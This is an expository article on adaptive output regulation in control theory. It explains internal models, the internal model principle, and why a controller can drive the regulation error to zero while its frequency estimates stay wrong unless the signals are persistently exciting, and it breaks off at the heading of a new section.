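# Asymptotic regulation without correct identification of the exosystem

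## Regulators, exosystems and internal models

Output regulation is the control theory problem of holding a measured quantity at its target while outside signals push it away. These signals are constants, sinusoids and other functions that a fixed differential equation generates, and a controller that contains the same equation can cancel them exactly. If their frequencies are unknown, an adaptive controller estimates them and adjusts the estimates as it runs. Such a controller can drive the quantity's deviation from its target to zero even though the estimates stay wrong, which makes it a useful test case for how much an AI system's successful behaviour reveals about the accuracy of its internal model.

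### A vibrating machine

Take a machine table that slides along a rail against friction. An unbalanced motor shakes it with a force $d(t)=A\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$, and an actuator can push on it with a force $u(t)$. If the mass and the friction coefficient are both one, the table's velocity $v$ obeys

$$\dot v=-v+u+d .$$

A sensor measures $v$, and the controller should bring it to zero. Marino, Santosuosso and Tomei (2008), in *Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Additive Sinusoidal Sensor Disturbances*, list helicopter vibration, active suspensions, disk drives and active noise control as real cases of the same kind, in which a periodic disturbance enters where the control does.

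The table is the *plant*, the system under control. The motor is the *exosystem*, an autonomous system that generates the disturbances and reference signals and that the controller cannot influence. The *regulation error* $e$, here $v$, is the measured quantity that the controller must drive to zero. The *ideal input* $u^*$ is the control input that keeps $e$ at zero; for a table already at rest, it is $-d$. A controller achieves *asymptotic regulation* if $e(t)$ tends to zero as $t \to \infty$ and all signals stay bounded.

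Two states are enough to write the motor's force as the output of a differential equation:

$$\dot w_1=\omega w_2,\qquad \dot w_2=-\omega w_1 .$$

The solution is $w_1=A\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$, $w_2=A\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$. The amplitude and phase come from the initial state, and only the frequency appears in the equation. A constant disturbance is simpler still, with one state and $\dot w=0$. Stacking such pieces gives the general linear problem,

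$$\dot w=Sw,\qquad \dot x=Ax+Bu+Pw,\qquad e=Cx+Qw,$$

where $x$ is the plant's state, $S$ holds the exosystem's frequencies, $P$ describes how the disturbance enters and $Q$ brings in the reference. Li and Weiss (2026), in *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems*, start from these equations with noise, and a direct path from input to error, added.

To find the ideal input, suppose that with zero error the plant moves in step with the exosystem, $x=\Pi w$ and $u^*=\Gamma w$ for some constant matrices. Substituting this and requiring it to hold for every $w$ gives the *regulator equations*:

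$$\Pi S=A\Pi+B\Gamma+P,\qquad C\Pi+Q=0 .$$

For the table, $\Pi=0$ and $\Gamma w=-d$. A less trivial case comes from the course chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle*: a plant with $\ddot y=a_1y+a_2\dot y+bu+c$, where $c$ is an unknown constant, has to follow $r=\beta\sin\omega t$. Setting $y=r$ and solving for the input gives

$$u^*=\tfrac1b\left[-(\omega^2+a_1)\,\beta\sin\omega t-a_2\,\beta\,\omega\cos\omega t-c\right].$$

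The plant's coefficients change the amplitude and phase of the sinusoid in $u^*$ but not its frequency. A linear controller can therefore work with a model of only the exosystem's frequencies and let feedback set the amplitude and phase. This requires that the plant not block, between input and output, any frequency that the ideal input contains.

One more property of the plant matters for most of the adaptive designs. Suppose the plant has a hidden state $z$:

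$$\dot z=az+e,\qquad \dot e=z+u+d .$$

With $e$ held at zero, the hidden state obeys $\dot z=az$. It decays if $a$ is negative, but if $a$ is positive, any nonzero $z$ grows exponentially while the sensor reads zero. A plant is *minimum phase* if its internal motion is stable when its output is held at zero, so this plant is minimum phase when $a$ is negative and not when $a$ is positive. On a minimum-phase plant, a controller can apply high-gain feedback to the error without destabilising the hidden state. Zha and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems*, still assume that the plant is minimum phase.

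### Integrators and oscillators

Return to the table, and let the disturbing force be constant for the moment. Plain feedback $u=-ke$ leaves a velocity of $d/(1+k)$, which a larger gain $k$ shrinks but never removes. Now add an integrator:

$$\dot\eta=e,\qquad u=-e-g\eta ,$$

with $g$ positive. The loop is stable, so under a constant force every signal settles to a constant. But $\eta$ can only settle if its rate of change, $e$, is zero. At that point $g\eta=d$, and the integrator supplies the cancelling force with no error to prompt it. The argument never used the value of $d$, the mass or the friction, only the stability of the loop. This is the integral term in the PID controllers of ordinary industrial practice. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, dates the underlying theory to the 1930s and work at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Error feedback alone buys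 accuracy with high gain, he notes, whereas feedback with a model of the signal's generator brings the final error to exactly zero at moderate gain.

Against a sinusoid an integrator is not enough, because an integrator on its own can hold a constant and nothing else. An oscillator takes its place:

$$\dot\eta_1=\omega_0\eta_2,\qquad \dot\eta_2=-\omega_0\eta_1+e,\qquad u=-e-20\,\eta_2 .$$

Let $\omega_0=\omega=10$ radians per second. This loop is also stable, so every signal, including the error, settles to a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$. If the error's sinusoid were nonzero, it would drive the oscillator at resonance, and the oscillator's amplitude would grow without bound. Signals in a stable loop stay bounded, so $e\to0$. The oscillator then runs freely with $20\,\eta_2=d$, at an amplitude and phase set by the transient.

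This depends on the match between $\omega_0$ and $\omega$. With a mismatch, the oscillator responds to a sinusoidal error by a finite amount and the resonance argument fails. The steady error has amplitude

$$\frac{A}{\left|\,2+i\omega+\dfrac{20\,i\omega}{\omega_0^2-\omega^2}\right|},$$

which is zero only in the limit $\omega\to\omega_0$. If the motor turns at 10.1 instead of 10, the table keeps about 11% of the vibration it would have with the oscillator switched off. At 10.5 it shakes about 5% *more* than with the oscillator off. Waiting does not help, since these are the amplitudes after all transients have gone.

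The integrator and the oscillator are both *internal models*, which are parts of a controller that can generate the ideal input when the error is zero. Once the controller has an internal model, it only remains to stabilise the plant and internal model together. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (2026) defines an internal model by this conversion of a regulation problem into a stabilisation problem.

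### The internal model principle

The *internal model principle* gives a condition under which a controller must contain an internal model. The name was in use by 1974, when it appeared in the subtitle of *Synthesis of multivariable regulators* (Francis, Sebakhy and Wonham, 1974), and the standard reference is *The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976). The principle concerns linear, time-invariant, finite-dimensional plants with deterministic disturbances and references. If a controller stabilises the loop and achieves asymptotic regulation, and continues to do so under small variations of the plant's parameters, then it must use feedback of the regulated variable, and its feedback path must contain a model of the dynamics of the disturbances and references, with one copy for each error signal. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based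 Output Regulation* (2026) points out that the internal model therefore becomes large when either the exosystem or the number of regulated outputs is large.

The premise about varying the plant is easy to skip over, and the theorem is false without it. Consider a plant on which a constant $w$ acts both as a push and as a target:

$$\dot x=-x+u+w,\qquad e=x-w .$$

The controller $u=0$ regulates this plant perfectly without an integrator, because $x$ settles at $w$ by itself. This relies on a coincidence between two numbers in the plant. If the friction coefficient is 1.1 instead of 1, $x$ settles at $w/1.1$, leaving a permanent error of about 9% of $w$. A controller that must regulate every plant in a neighbourhood of this one cannot rely on such a coincidence, so it must contain an integrator.

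The perturbations apply to the plant and not to the controller, as Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) stress in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*. An engineer may be wrong about the friction and still get zero error. The table shows the effect of a one percent error in the engineer's value for the frequency.

Wonham's later note explains the principle using sets and functions instead of linear algebra. Under error feedback, outside signals reach the controller only through the error. During perfect regulation the error is zero, so the controller runs on its own but must still keep up with a moving exosystem. Its own dynamics must therefore reproduce the exosystem's. The argument also requires what Wonham calls exosystem detectability, which means that the controller's state still reflects what the exosystem is doing during perfect regulation. Where that fails, he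 suggests replacing the exosystem by its observable part. In the example of the do-nothing controller, the ideal input is zero, so there is nothing to reproduce.

### When the frequency is unknown

The exosystem's frequency can change when a motor changes speed, and often nobody has measured it. Bin and colleagues observe that the classical regulators of the 1970s and their first nonlinear successors could not handle uncertainty in the exosystem. The natural remedy is an *adaptive internal model*, whose parameters the controller adjusts during operation.

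Sources differ on whom to credit for it. Marino and colleagues refer to Nikiforov (1998), *Adaptive Non-linear Tracking with Complete Compensation of Unknown Disturbances*. Bin and colleagues also trace the canonical internal model, now the standard form, to Nikiforov, and say that Serrani, Isidori and Marconi later formalised it. *Adaptive Observers as Nonlinear Internal Models* (Delli Priscoli, Marconi and Isidori, 2004) credits the first solution for an uncertain exosystem, in a special class of systems, to *Semi-global nonlinear output regulation with adaptive internal model* (Serrani, Isidori and Marconi, 2001). That 2001 design covers a class of nonlinear minimum-phase plants under a linear exosystem of unknown frequencies, and runs a robust stabiliser in parallel with an adaptively tuned internal model. *Output regulation of linear systems with adaptive internal model* (Marino and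 Tomei, 2001) treated linear plants.

The obvious way to build an adaptive internal model is to keep the error-driven oscillator and turn its frequency into a dial. *Data-Driven Adaptive Output Regulation of Unknown Linear Systems* (2025) uses an internal model of this type, with an adjustable matrix. The canonical form puts the unknown somewhere else. It consists of a stable filter, which the designer fixes once and for all, and a tunable readout. For a single sinusoid the filter can be

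$$\dot\eta_1=\eta_2,\qquad \dot\eta_2=-m_0\eta_1-m_1\eta_2+u ,$$

with $m_0$ and $m_1$ any positive numbers. Feed it the ideal input, a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$. After a transient $\eta_1$ is also a sinusoid of that frequency, so $\dot\eta_2=-\omega^2\eta_1$, and rearranging the second equation gives

$$u^*=(m_0-\omega^2)\,\eta_1+m_1\eta_2 .$$

A fixed weighted sum of the filter's states therefore reproduces the ideal input, and one of the weights depends on the unknown frequency. If the controller applies this sum as its input, the filter's damping and stiffness cancel, leaving $\ddot\eta_1=-\omega^2\eta_1$, the oscillator from before. The same construction works for several sinusoids, with two filter states for each sinusoid and one more for a constant.

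Since the controller does not have the right weights, it uses estimates:

$$u=\hat\psi_1\eta_1+\hat\psi_2\eta_2-ke .$$

What makes this form attractive is that the unknown numbers now multiply signals the controller can read off, and they do so linearly, whereas a frequency inside a sine function does not enter linearly at all. Standard adaptive control then applies. In the simplest case, where the input acts directly on the rate of change of the error, the rule that Liu, Chen and Huang (2008), in *Parameter Convergence with an Adaptive Output Regulation Problem*, use amounts to

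$$\dot{\hat\psi}_i=-\gamma\,e\,\eta_i ,$$

with $\gamma$ a positive constant. Each weight moves in proportion to the error times the filter state it multiplies. The adjustment dies out along with the error, whether or not the weights are right by then.

Asymptotic regulation is a separate goal from *identification*, the convergence of the parameter estimates to their true values, which determine the frequencies. Liu and colleagues prove the two in separate theorems, and the identification theorem requires conditions that the regulation theorem does not. They wrote the paper because an earlier solution of the regulation problem had left open whether its estimates converged. Zha and Zhang prove exact regulation for a wide class of plants and state that they require neither parameter convergence nor persistent excitation, a condition on how richly the signals vary.

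Li and Weiss, by contrast, take on both tasks and compute their controller from the frequencies they have identified. They look only for the *active frequencies*, those present in the current signal, rather than all the frequencies the exosystem could produce. A frequency that is absent from the exosystem's initial state does not appear in the measurements and is not needed to regulate the current signal.

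## Why the error vanishes while the estimates stay wrong

The adaptation rule of the canonical internal model can leave the weights wrong even when the regulation error converges to zero, and two short differential equations show why.

### The error equations

Suppose the disturbance on the machine table is a weighted sum of signals that the controller can read, with constant weights $\theta$ that it does not have:

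$$d(t)=-\phi(t)^{T}\theta .$$

The ideal input is then $\phi^T\theta$. The controller applies the same sum with estimates $\hat\theta$ in place of $\theta$, and adds error feedback: $u=\phi^T\hat\theta-(k-1)e$. Write $\tilde\theta=\hat\theta-\theta$ for the parameter error. The table's equation and the adaptation rule become

$$\dot e=-ke+\phi^{T}\tilde\theta,\qquad \dot{\tilde\theta}=-g\,\phi\,e ,$$

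with $k$ and $g$ positive constants. The vector $\phi$, which multiplies the parameter error in the first equation, is the *regressor*. In the canonical internal model the filter states take its place. The filter's deviation from its ideal motion then adds one more term to the first equation, and on a minimum-phase plant a large enough $k$ overcomes it; the gain condition in the main theorem of Zha and Zhang serves this purpose.

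The parameter error may have many components, but it affects the table only through the single number $\phi^T\tilde\theta$. Any parameter error that makes this number zero cannot be detected from the measurements.

To show that the error vanishes, take

$$V=\tfrac12 e^2+\tfrac1{2g}\,\tilde\theta^{T}\tilde\theta .$$

This is a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the system's state that never increases as the system runs. Its rate of change is

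$$\dot V=e\,(-ke+\phi^T\tilde\theta)+\tfrac1g\,\tilde\theta^T(-g\,\phi\,e)=-ke^2 .$$

The adaptation rule is designed to make the two terms containing the parameter error cancel. A designer would prefer a rule that also put a negative multiple of $\tilde\theta^T\tilde\theta$ on the right-hand side, since that would force both errors to vanish. But the controller cannot measure $\tilde\theta$, so it cannot apply a correction proportional to it.

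Since $V$ never increases, $e$ and $\tilde\theta$ stay bounded. Integrating $\dot V$ gives

$$k\int_0^t e(s)^2\,ds=V(0)-V(t)\le V(0),$$

so the integral of $e^2$ has a finite limit. That alone does not force $e$ to zero, because a function with a finite integral can go on spiking to the same height for ever if the spikes get narrower fast enough. *Barbalat's lemma* excludes the spikes: if a function is uniformly continuous and its integral has a finite limit, the function tends to zero. As *Convergence of incremental adaptive systems* (2013) explains, adaptive control depends on the lemma because a Lyapunov function with a strictly negative derivative is hard to find for time-varying systems.

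A function with a bounded derivative is uniformly continuous. If the regressor is bounded, then $\dot e=-ke+\phi^T\tilde\theta$ is bounded, and so is $2e\dot e$, the derivative of $e^2$. By the lemma, $e\to0$.

Now apply the lemma a second time, to $\dot e$. Its integral from $0$ to $t$ is $e(t)-e(0)$, which tends to the finite limit $-e(0)$. Its derivative is

$$\ddot e=-k\dot e+\dot\phi^T\tilde\theta-g\,\phi^T\phi\,e ,$$

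which is bounded if the regressor's rate of change is bounded too. So $\dot e\to0$, and the first error equation leaves

$$\phi^T\tilde\theta=\dot e+ke\;\to\;0 .$$

The error $e$ and the product of the regressor and the parameter error both tend to zero. The length of the parameter error also converges, because $V$ decreases to a limit and the contribution of $e$ to $V$ vanishes. The length can converge to zero, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

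The same gap appears throughout adaptive control. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018) recall in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* that the tracking error converges under any external reference input, but the parameter error converges only under persistent excitation.

### Two forces and one sum

Suppose two steady forces act on the table, one from a slight tilt of the rail and one from a draught, and the controller estimates each one. The regressor is constant at $(1,1)$. The parameter error starts at $(3,1)$, with the table at rest, $k=3$ and $g=1$.

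Both estimates obey the same equation, $\dot{\tilde\theta}_i=-e$, so they move by equal amounts and the difference between their errors stays at 2 for ever. Only the sum can change. Solving the equations gives

$$e(t)=4\exp(-t)-4\exp(-2t),\qquad \tilde\theta_1+\tilde\theta_2=8\exp(-t)-4\exp(-2t).$$

The table's velocity rises to 1 after 0.7 seconds and has fallen below 0.0002 after 10 seconds. The parameter errors now must add up to zero and differ by 2, so they end at $(1,-1)$. The table stands still because the controller overestimates the correction for one force by exactly as much as it underestimates the correction for the other.

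The second estimate started with an error of 1 and finished with an error of $-1$, so adaptation did not improve it. The result is worse from a starting error of $(3,0)$. The second estimate is exactly right at first, but the rule moves it to an error of $-1.5$ because the rule cannot attribute the error to the first estimate alone. The length of the whole error vector does shrink, from 3 to about 2.1, as the Lyapunov function requires. A starting error of $(2,2)$, however, ends at $(0,0)$, with both estimates correct. With this regressor, the final error depends on the starting point, so the estimates end up correct only by chance.

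When only one parameter is unknown, its estimate must converge to the true value unless the regressor $\phi$ tends to zero, because the length of $\tilde\theta$ converges and $\phi\tilde\theta$ tends to zero. This probably explains why the estimate approaches the true value in a simulation by Zha and Zhang, though their theorem does not guarantee it. In the simulation, a pendulum with one unknown constant follows a reference. The true constant is 0.75 and the estimate starts at 1. In the last quarter of the run, the peak tracking error is about $10^{-15}$ of the peak reference, which is the limit of numerical precision. With the estimate frozen at 1, it is about $5\times10^{-4}$.

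In the example of the two forces the estimates settle, but in general they need not. The distance they travel depends on the integral of $|e|$, while the Lyapunov function bounds only the integral of $e^2$. If the error shrinks like $1/t$, the integral of $e^2$ is finite but the integral of $|e|$ is infinite. For $k=g=1$, there is a bounded regressor that gives exactly $e(t)=-1/(1+t)$. It stays almost perpendicular to the parameter error and turns with it ever more slowly. The length of the parameter error falls from $\sqrt2$ to 1, while its direction turns through an angle that grows like $\log t$, so the table comes to rest but the estimates circle the true values forever. If the regressor is made of a fixed set of sinusoids, the estimates do settle, though possibly at wrong values.

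### A regulator for an unknown number of sinusoids

Marino and Tomei built a complete regulator on this kind of argument in *Output Regulation for Linear Minimum Phase Systems with Unknown Order Exosystem* (2005). One of their earlier designs converged exponentially to the unknown exosystem, but it required knowing the exact number of frequencies, and all of them had to be active. They asked whether knowing an upper bound on the number would be enough.

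The theorem states that if the plant is minimum phase, the states of plant and controller stay bounded and the regulation error tends to zero from every initial condition. The plant must also be linear, with one input, one measured error and matrices that the designer knows. It must be controllable and observable, which means that the input can steer its whole state and that the state can be reconstructed from the input and the error. The exosystem has at most $m$ distinct positive frequencies, whose values, amplitudes and phases are all unknown. Each frequency must be able to appear in the ideal input, but the exosystem can start from any initial state, so some or all of its oscillators may have zero amplitude.

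The controller does not estimate the frequencies directly. Its unknowns are the coefficients of the polynomial

$$s^{2m}+\theta_1s^{2m-2}+\dots+\theta_m ,$$

whose roots are $\pm i\omega_1,\dots,\pm i\omega_m$. An *adaptive observer* runs a copy of the equations for plant and exosystem and predicts the regulation error from it. The difference between the measured error $e$ and the predicted error $\hat e$ then corrects both the copy's state and the coefficients:

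$$\dot{\hat\theta}_i=g_i\,\mu_i\,(e-\hat e).$$

The regressor $\mu$ consists of filtered versions of the plant's input and error. If $\tilde z$ is the error in the observer's state and $\tilde\theta$ now stands for the true coefficients minus the estimates, the Lyapunov function and its derivative are

$$V=\tilde z^TP\tilde z+\tilde\theta^TG^{-1}\tilde\theta,\qquad \dot V=-\tilde z^TQ\tilde z ,$$

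where $P$ and $Q$ are positive definite matrices and $G$ holds the gains $g_i$. The parameter error is again absent from $\dot V$. One use of Barbalat's lemma gives $\tilde z\to0$, and a second gives $\mu^T\tilde\theta\to0$.

The lemma requires a bounded regressor, so the proof must show that $\mu$ is bounded, a step with no counterpart in the two-line example. $\mu$ comes from the plant's input and error, which might still grow without limit at this stage of the proof. Marino and Tomei show that the plant's contributions to the filters cancel, so apart from a transient, $\mu$ depends only on the ideal input, which is a bounded sum of sinusoids. The observer's part of the argument therefore holds whatever input the controller applies.

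The choice of input comes last. When the input acts directly on the rate of change of the error, their control law produces

$$\dot e=-ke+\tilde z_2+\mu^T\tilde\theta ,$$

with $\tilde z_2$ one component of the observer's error. This is the first error equation again with an extra term. Both $\tilde z_2$ and $\mu^T\tilde\theta$ tend to zero, so $e$ does as well. For plants in which the input acts on the error less directly, Marino and Tomei construct the input in stages through a chain of filters.

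They tested the regulator on a plant with two states:

$$\dot x_1=x_2+u+w_1,\qquad \dot x_2=u,\qquad e=x_1 .$$

The disturbance $w_1$ is $\sin 2t$ for the first 30 seconds and zero afterwards. The controller estimates one unknown parameter, the square of the frequency, whose true value is 4. Its feedback gain is $k=5$ and its adaptation gain is 1000. After the disturbance stops, the frequency estimate is no longer correct, which Marino and Tomei attribute to the loss of persistent excitation. The regulation error still converges to zero because the theorem holds from every initial condition, including the state at 30 seconds, when the exosystem stops producing a signal.

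The equations explain why the estimate leaves 4. At the switch, the disturbance jumps from about $-0.3$ to zero while the observer's copy of the exosystem is still oscillating. The prediction is briefly wrong, and the regressor has not yet decayed, so the large adaptation gain moves the estimate. The regressor then decays because the ideal input that drives it is now zero, and adaptation stops wherever the estimate is. The product $\mu\tilde\theta$ vanishes because $\mu$ does, so nothing drives $\tilde\theta$ to zero.

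Zhang and Serrani, in *Semiglobal Robust Output Regulation with Generalized Immersion* (2008), ran a similar test on a nonlinear plant. In their example, the exosystem's frequency was known and four unknown parameters encoded its initial state. While the exosystem ran, the regulation error and all four parameter errors converged to zero. In a second run, they turned the exosystem off at 60 seconds, and the regulation error still converged but the parameter errors did not. The result is not limited to holding the output at zero. Marino and Tomei, in *Global Tracking for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, make the output of a nonlinear plant follow any smooth bounded reference despite unknown sinusoids, and their Lyapunov derivative likewise bounds the tracking and observer errors but not the parameter errors.

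The whole disturbance disappears in both switch-off tests, but the estimates can also stay wrong while a disturbance persists. An example is an exosystem with one active and one silent frequency.

### One active frequency and a model of two

Let the exosystem have frequencies 2 and 3, and let its initial state contain only the first, so that the ideal input is a multiple of $\sin 2t$. The controller has an internal model for two frequencies, with characteristic polynomial

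$$s^4+as^2+b .$$

The true coefficients come from $(s^2+4)(s^2+9)$ and are $a=13$, $b=36$. To find out which other coefficients would serve, substitute $y=\sin 2t$ into the differential equation that the polynomial stands for:

$$\frac{d^4y}{dt^4}+a\,\frac{d^2y}{dt^2}+b\,y=(16-4a+b)\sin 2t .$$

The internal model can generate $\sin 2t$ if and only if the bracket is zero. This is one equation in two unknowns, and its solutions form a line.

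| $a$ | $b$ | Frequencies in the model | $16-4a+b$ | Generates $\sin 2t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 36 | 2 and 3 (true) | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 2 and 1 | 0 | yes |
| 20 | 64 | 2 and 4 | 0 | yes |
| 10 | 9 | 1 and 3 | −15 | no |

On the line, $b=4a-16$, and the polynomial factors into $(s^2+4)(s^2+a-4)$. Only the second factor depends on $a$, which can take any value. When $a$ is below 4, this factor describes exponential growth and decay instead of an oscillation, but the model can still generate $\sin 2t$. So a controller that has reached zero error must have the active frequency right, but its value for the absent frequency can be anything.

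The geometry is the same as for the two steady forces. The filtered signals that multiply the errors in $a$ and $b$ are a second derivative and the signal itself. For a sinusoid of frequency 2, the second derivative is $-4$ times the signal, so once the filters have settled, the regressor is $(-4,1)$ times a sinusoid. Its size and sign change, but it stays on one line in the plane of $a$ and $b$. With equal adaptation gains, the estimates then move only parallel to that line, so their value of $a+4b$ stays constant.

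In the last row of the table, the model starts with frequencies 1 and 3, so it has the absent frequency right and the active one wrong. The estimates move along the line $a+4b=46$ until they meet the line $b=4a-16$, at $a\approx6.5$ and $b\approx9.9$. The polynomial there has frequencies 2 and about 1.57, so adaptation has corrected the active frequency but moved the other away from its correct value of 1.

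The Lyapunov argument does not require the true coefficients either. It requires only that $\phi^T\theta$ equal the ideal input, which holds for both $(5,4)$ and $(13,36)$, so the whole proof works with $(5,4)$ in place of the true value. Zha and Zhang make this explicit by stating their assumptions for a "comparison parameter", which must reproduce the ideal input but need not equal the physical parameter.

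Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2010), in *A design solution to the problem of adaptive output regulation*, describe the set of indistinguishable models for any number of frequencies. Let the controller model $m$ of them while $r\le m$ are present in the ideal input. A differential equation of order $2m$ for $u^*$ has $2m$ coefficients, collected in a vector $c$. Writing the equation down together with its first $2m-1$ derivatives gives a linear system

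$$\ell=-A\,c ,$$

where $\ell$ and the symmetric matrix $A$ contain only $u^*$ and its derivatives. The matrix has rank $2r$. If $c_\star$ is one solution, then so is $c_\star+c_k$ for every $c_k$ with $Ac_k=0$, and these $c_k$ form a space of dimension $2(m-r)$. For two modelled frequencies and one active one, that is a plane and not a line, because Isidori and colleagues also allow odd powers of $s$, which the polynomial $s^4+as^2+b$ rules out in advance.

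All these coefficient vectors give the same prediction for the ideal input. Its next derivative, of order $4m$, is $-\ell^Tc$, and changing $c$ by $c_k$ changes this prediction by $-\ell^Tc_k=c_\star^TAc_k=0$. The candidates agree on every derivative of the signal, so observing it for longer cannot distinguish them.

The estimates are ambiguous because the internal model has more parameters than necessary and the signal is not rich enough to determine them all. Removing either cause helps. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge when the internal model is minimal, and persistent excitation is the general condition on the signal. The design in *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems* instead avoids the ambiguity by determining the number of active frequencies along with their values.

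### Why this is consistent with the internal model principle

The internal model principle appears to forbid all of this, since these controllers keep the error at zero with the wrong frequencies.

The reasoning behind the theorem of Francis and Wonham carries over to adaptive controllers, although the theorem itself covers only linear ones. An adaptive controller is nonlinear because it multiplies estimates by signals, and both change. When the error is exactly zero, the adaptation rule gives $\dot{\hat\theta}=0$, so the estimates are constant and the internal model becomes a linear system with fixed coefficients. This system must produce the ideal input without any information from outside. If the ideal input is $\sin 2t$, the coefficients must satisfy $16-4a+b=0$, which means that the internal model contains the factor $s^2+4$.

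So the controller contains an exact model of the generator of the signal it cancels. It may also contain a second oscillator with an arbitrary frequency. When regulation is perfect, that oscillator is at rest, because any motion would reach the plant and produce an error. The internal model principle requires the controller to include certain dynamics, but it allows additional ones at any frequency.

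The exosystem's oscillator at frequency 3 is exempt from the principle for a different reason. It stays at rest, so the controller's state has no motion to reflect, and Wonham's condition of exosystem detectability fails. In the simulation with $\sin 2t$, the entire exosystem is at rest after 30 seconds, so the ideal input is zero, and every value of the frequency estimate generates it.

The regulation error can be zero only if the mistakes in the estimates do not affect the ideal input. This is consistent with the fixed oscillator on the machine table, where a one percent error in the active frequency left 11% of the vibration. An adaptive controller with the same mistake would have a nonzero regulation error, which would keep changing the estimates.

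The definitions in this literature therefore refer to the input. Isidori and colleagues say that a filter and its readout have the "internal model property" when, for every permitted exosystem state, they reproduce the ideal input and the filter's state converges to the motion that does so. The definition does not require the parameters to match those of the exosystem. Zha and Zhang likewise prove that the internal model's output and the complete control signal both converge to the ideal input, whether or not the estimates converge. In *An adaptive learning regulator for uncertain minimum phase systems*, Marino and Tomei (2011) prove that the errors in output and control input both vanish when the regulator models more frequencies than are present, but they obtain exponential convergence only when the modelled frequencies are exactly the active ones.

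Delli Priscoli and colleagues treat an unknown constant as the output of a trivial exosystem, $\dot\theta=0$, and its estimate as the state of an integrator. On this view, the estimates are part of the adaptive internal model's state, just as the state of an oscillator is. The internal model can generate the ideal input for every frequency in the permitted range if its estimates are free to take any value. With the estimates at their current values, $(5,4)$, it can generate only combinations of sinusoids with frequencies 1 and 2. If the silent oscillator at frequency 3 starts up, the error returns and adaptation has to begin again.

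## Persistent excitation and when the estimates become correct

Suppose the oscillator at frequency 3 does start up and keeps running. The ideal input now contains a multiple of $\sin 3t$ as well as one of $\sin 2t$, and an internal model with the polynomial $s^4+as^2+b$ can generate it only if

$$16-4a+b=0,\qquad 81-9a+b=0 .$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $5a=65$, so $a=13$ and $b=36$, and adaptation can stop only at these true values. The amplitude of the new sinusoid appears in neither equation, so even a weak signal at frequency 3 determines both coefficients, although adaptation takes longer than with a strong one.

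This is an instance of a general condition called persistent excitation. Yao and Zhang (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limit of the Stochastic Gradient Identification Algorithm*, credit the concept to a 1966 paper by Åström and Bohlin on identifying systems from recorded data.

### The excitation condition

A regressor $\phi(t)$ is *persistently exciting* if there are positive constants $T$ and $\alpha$ such that

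$$\int_t^{t+T}\phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^T\,d\tau\;\ge\;\alpha I\qquad\text{for every } t\ge0 .$$

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, add an upper bound of the same form, which excludes unbounded regressors. The inequality is between matrices, and it means that for every vector $c$ of length one,

$$\int_t^{t+T}\big(c^T\phi(\tau)\big)^2\,d\tau\;\ge\;\alpha .$$

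The vector $c$ is a direction in parameter space. The parameter error enters the error equation only through $\phi^T\tilde\theta$, so $c^T\phi$ is the effect of a unit parameter error in that direction. The condition therefore means that a parameter error in any direction would have a noticeable effect during every interval of $T$ seconds. The same $T$ and $\alpha$ must work for all directions and starting times.

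A large signal can fail this test, and so can one that lasts for ever. In the example of the two steady forces the regressor was $(1,1)$, and for the direction $(1,-1)$ the integral is zero. Making the regressor a thousand times larger or waiting for a year does not change that. Nor is it enough for the regressor to keep moving. Cao and colleagues give the example $(\sin t,-\sin t)$, for which the integral over any window of length $\pi$ is

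$$\frac{\pi}{2}\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix gives zero for the direction $(1,1)$ because the regressor only moves back and forth along one line. Excitation can also end, as in Marino and Tomei's simulation, where the sinusoid stops after 30 seconds. The single regressor is exciting while the disturbance lasts, but no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition for later windows.

Without the filters, the regressor in the two-frequency model with both sinusoids active is $(-4,1)$ times one sinusoid plus $(-9,1)$ times the other. These vectors are not parallel, so every direction gets some excitation. When both amplitudes are 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the long-run average of $\phi\phi^T$ is about 0.13. Reducing the amplitude at frequency 3 to 0.1 lowers this eigenvalue to about 0.007, so the persistent excitation condition still holds, but with a smaller $\alpha$.

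To see that persistent excitation makes the estimates correct, recall that $\phi^T\tilde\theta$ tends to zero and that adaptation slows to a halt along with the regulation error. Late in the run, then, $\tilde\theta$ hardly changes within a window of length $T$, and one can treat it as a constant there:

$$\int_t^{t+T}\big(\phi^T\tilde\theta\big)^2d\tau\;\approx\;\tilde\theta(t)^T\left[\int_t^{t+T}\phi\phi^T d\tau\right]\tilde\theta(t)\;\ge\;\alpha\,|\tilde\theta(t)|^2 .$$

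The left side tends to zero, so $\tilde\theta$ does too. Liu and colleagues prove a similar lemma, with an absolute value in place of the square. They point out that the lemma also applies to nonlinear plants, because it does not require the parameter error to obey a linear differential equation, an assumption common in the literature on linear plants.

The converse is false. Take the *gradient estimator* for a single parameter, which moves the estimate in proportion to the regressor times the error in predicting a measured signal $\phi\theta$. Its parameter error obeys $\dot{\tilde\theta}=-\gamma\phi^2\tilde\theta$, and so

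$$\tilde\theta(t)=\tilde\theta(0)\,\exp\!\Big(-\gamma\int_0^t\phi(\tau)^2d\tau\Big).$$

If $\phi=1/\sqrt{1+t}$, the integral of $\phi^2$ is $\log(1+t)$ and the error shrinks like $(1+t)^{-\gamma}$. The error goes to zero even though the regressor also goes to zero and so is not persistently exciting. If $\phi=1/(1+t)$, the integral never exceeds 1, so the error never falls below a fraction $\exp(-\gamma)$ of its initial value.

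The gradient estimator needs persistent excitation to converge exponentially. *Conditions for Convergence of Dynamic Regressor Extension and Mixing Parameter Estimator* (2020) recalls that the two are equivalent, and that a strictly weaker condition, generalised persistent excitation, is enough for convergence but not for an exponential rate. *Accurate Parameter Estimation for Risk-aware Autonomous Systems* (2020) states the equivalence in terms of uniformity. Under persistent excitation, the error is below a given size after a waiting time that does not depend on the start time.

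### Counting spectral lines

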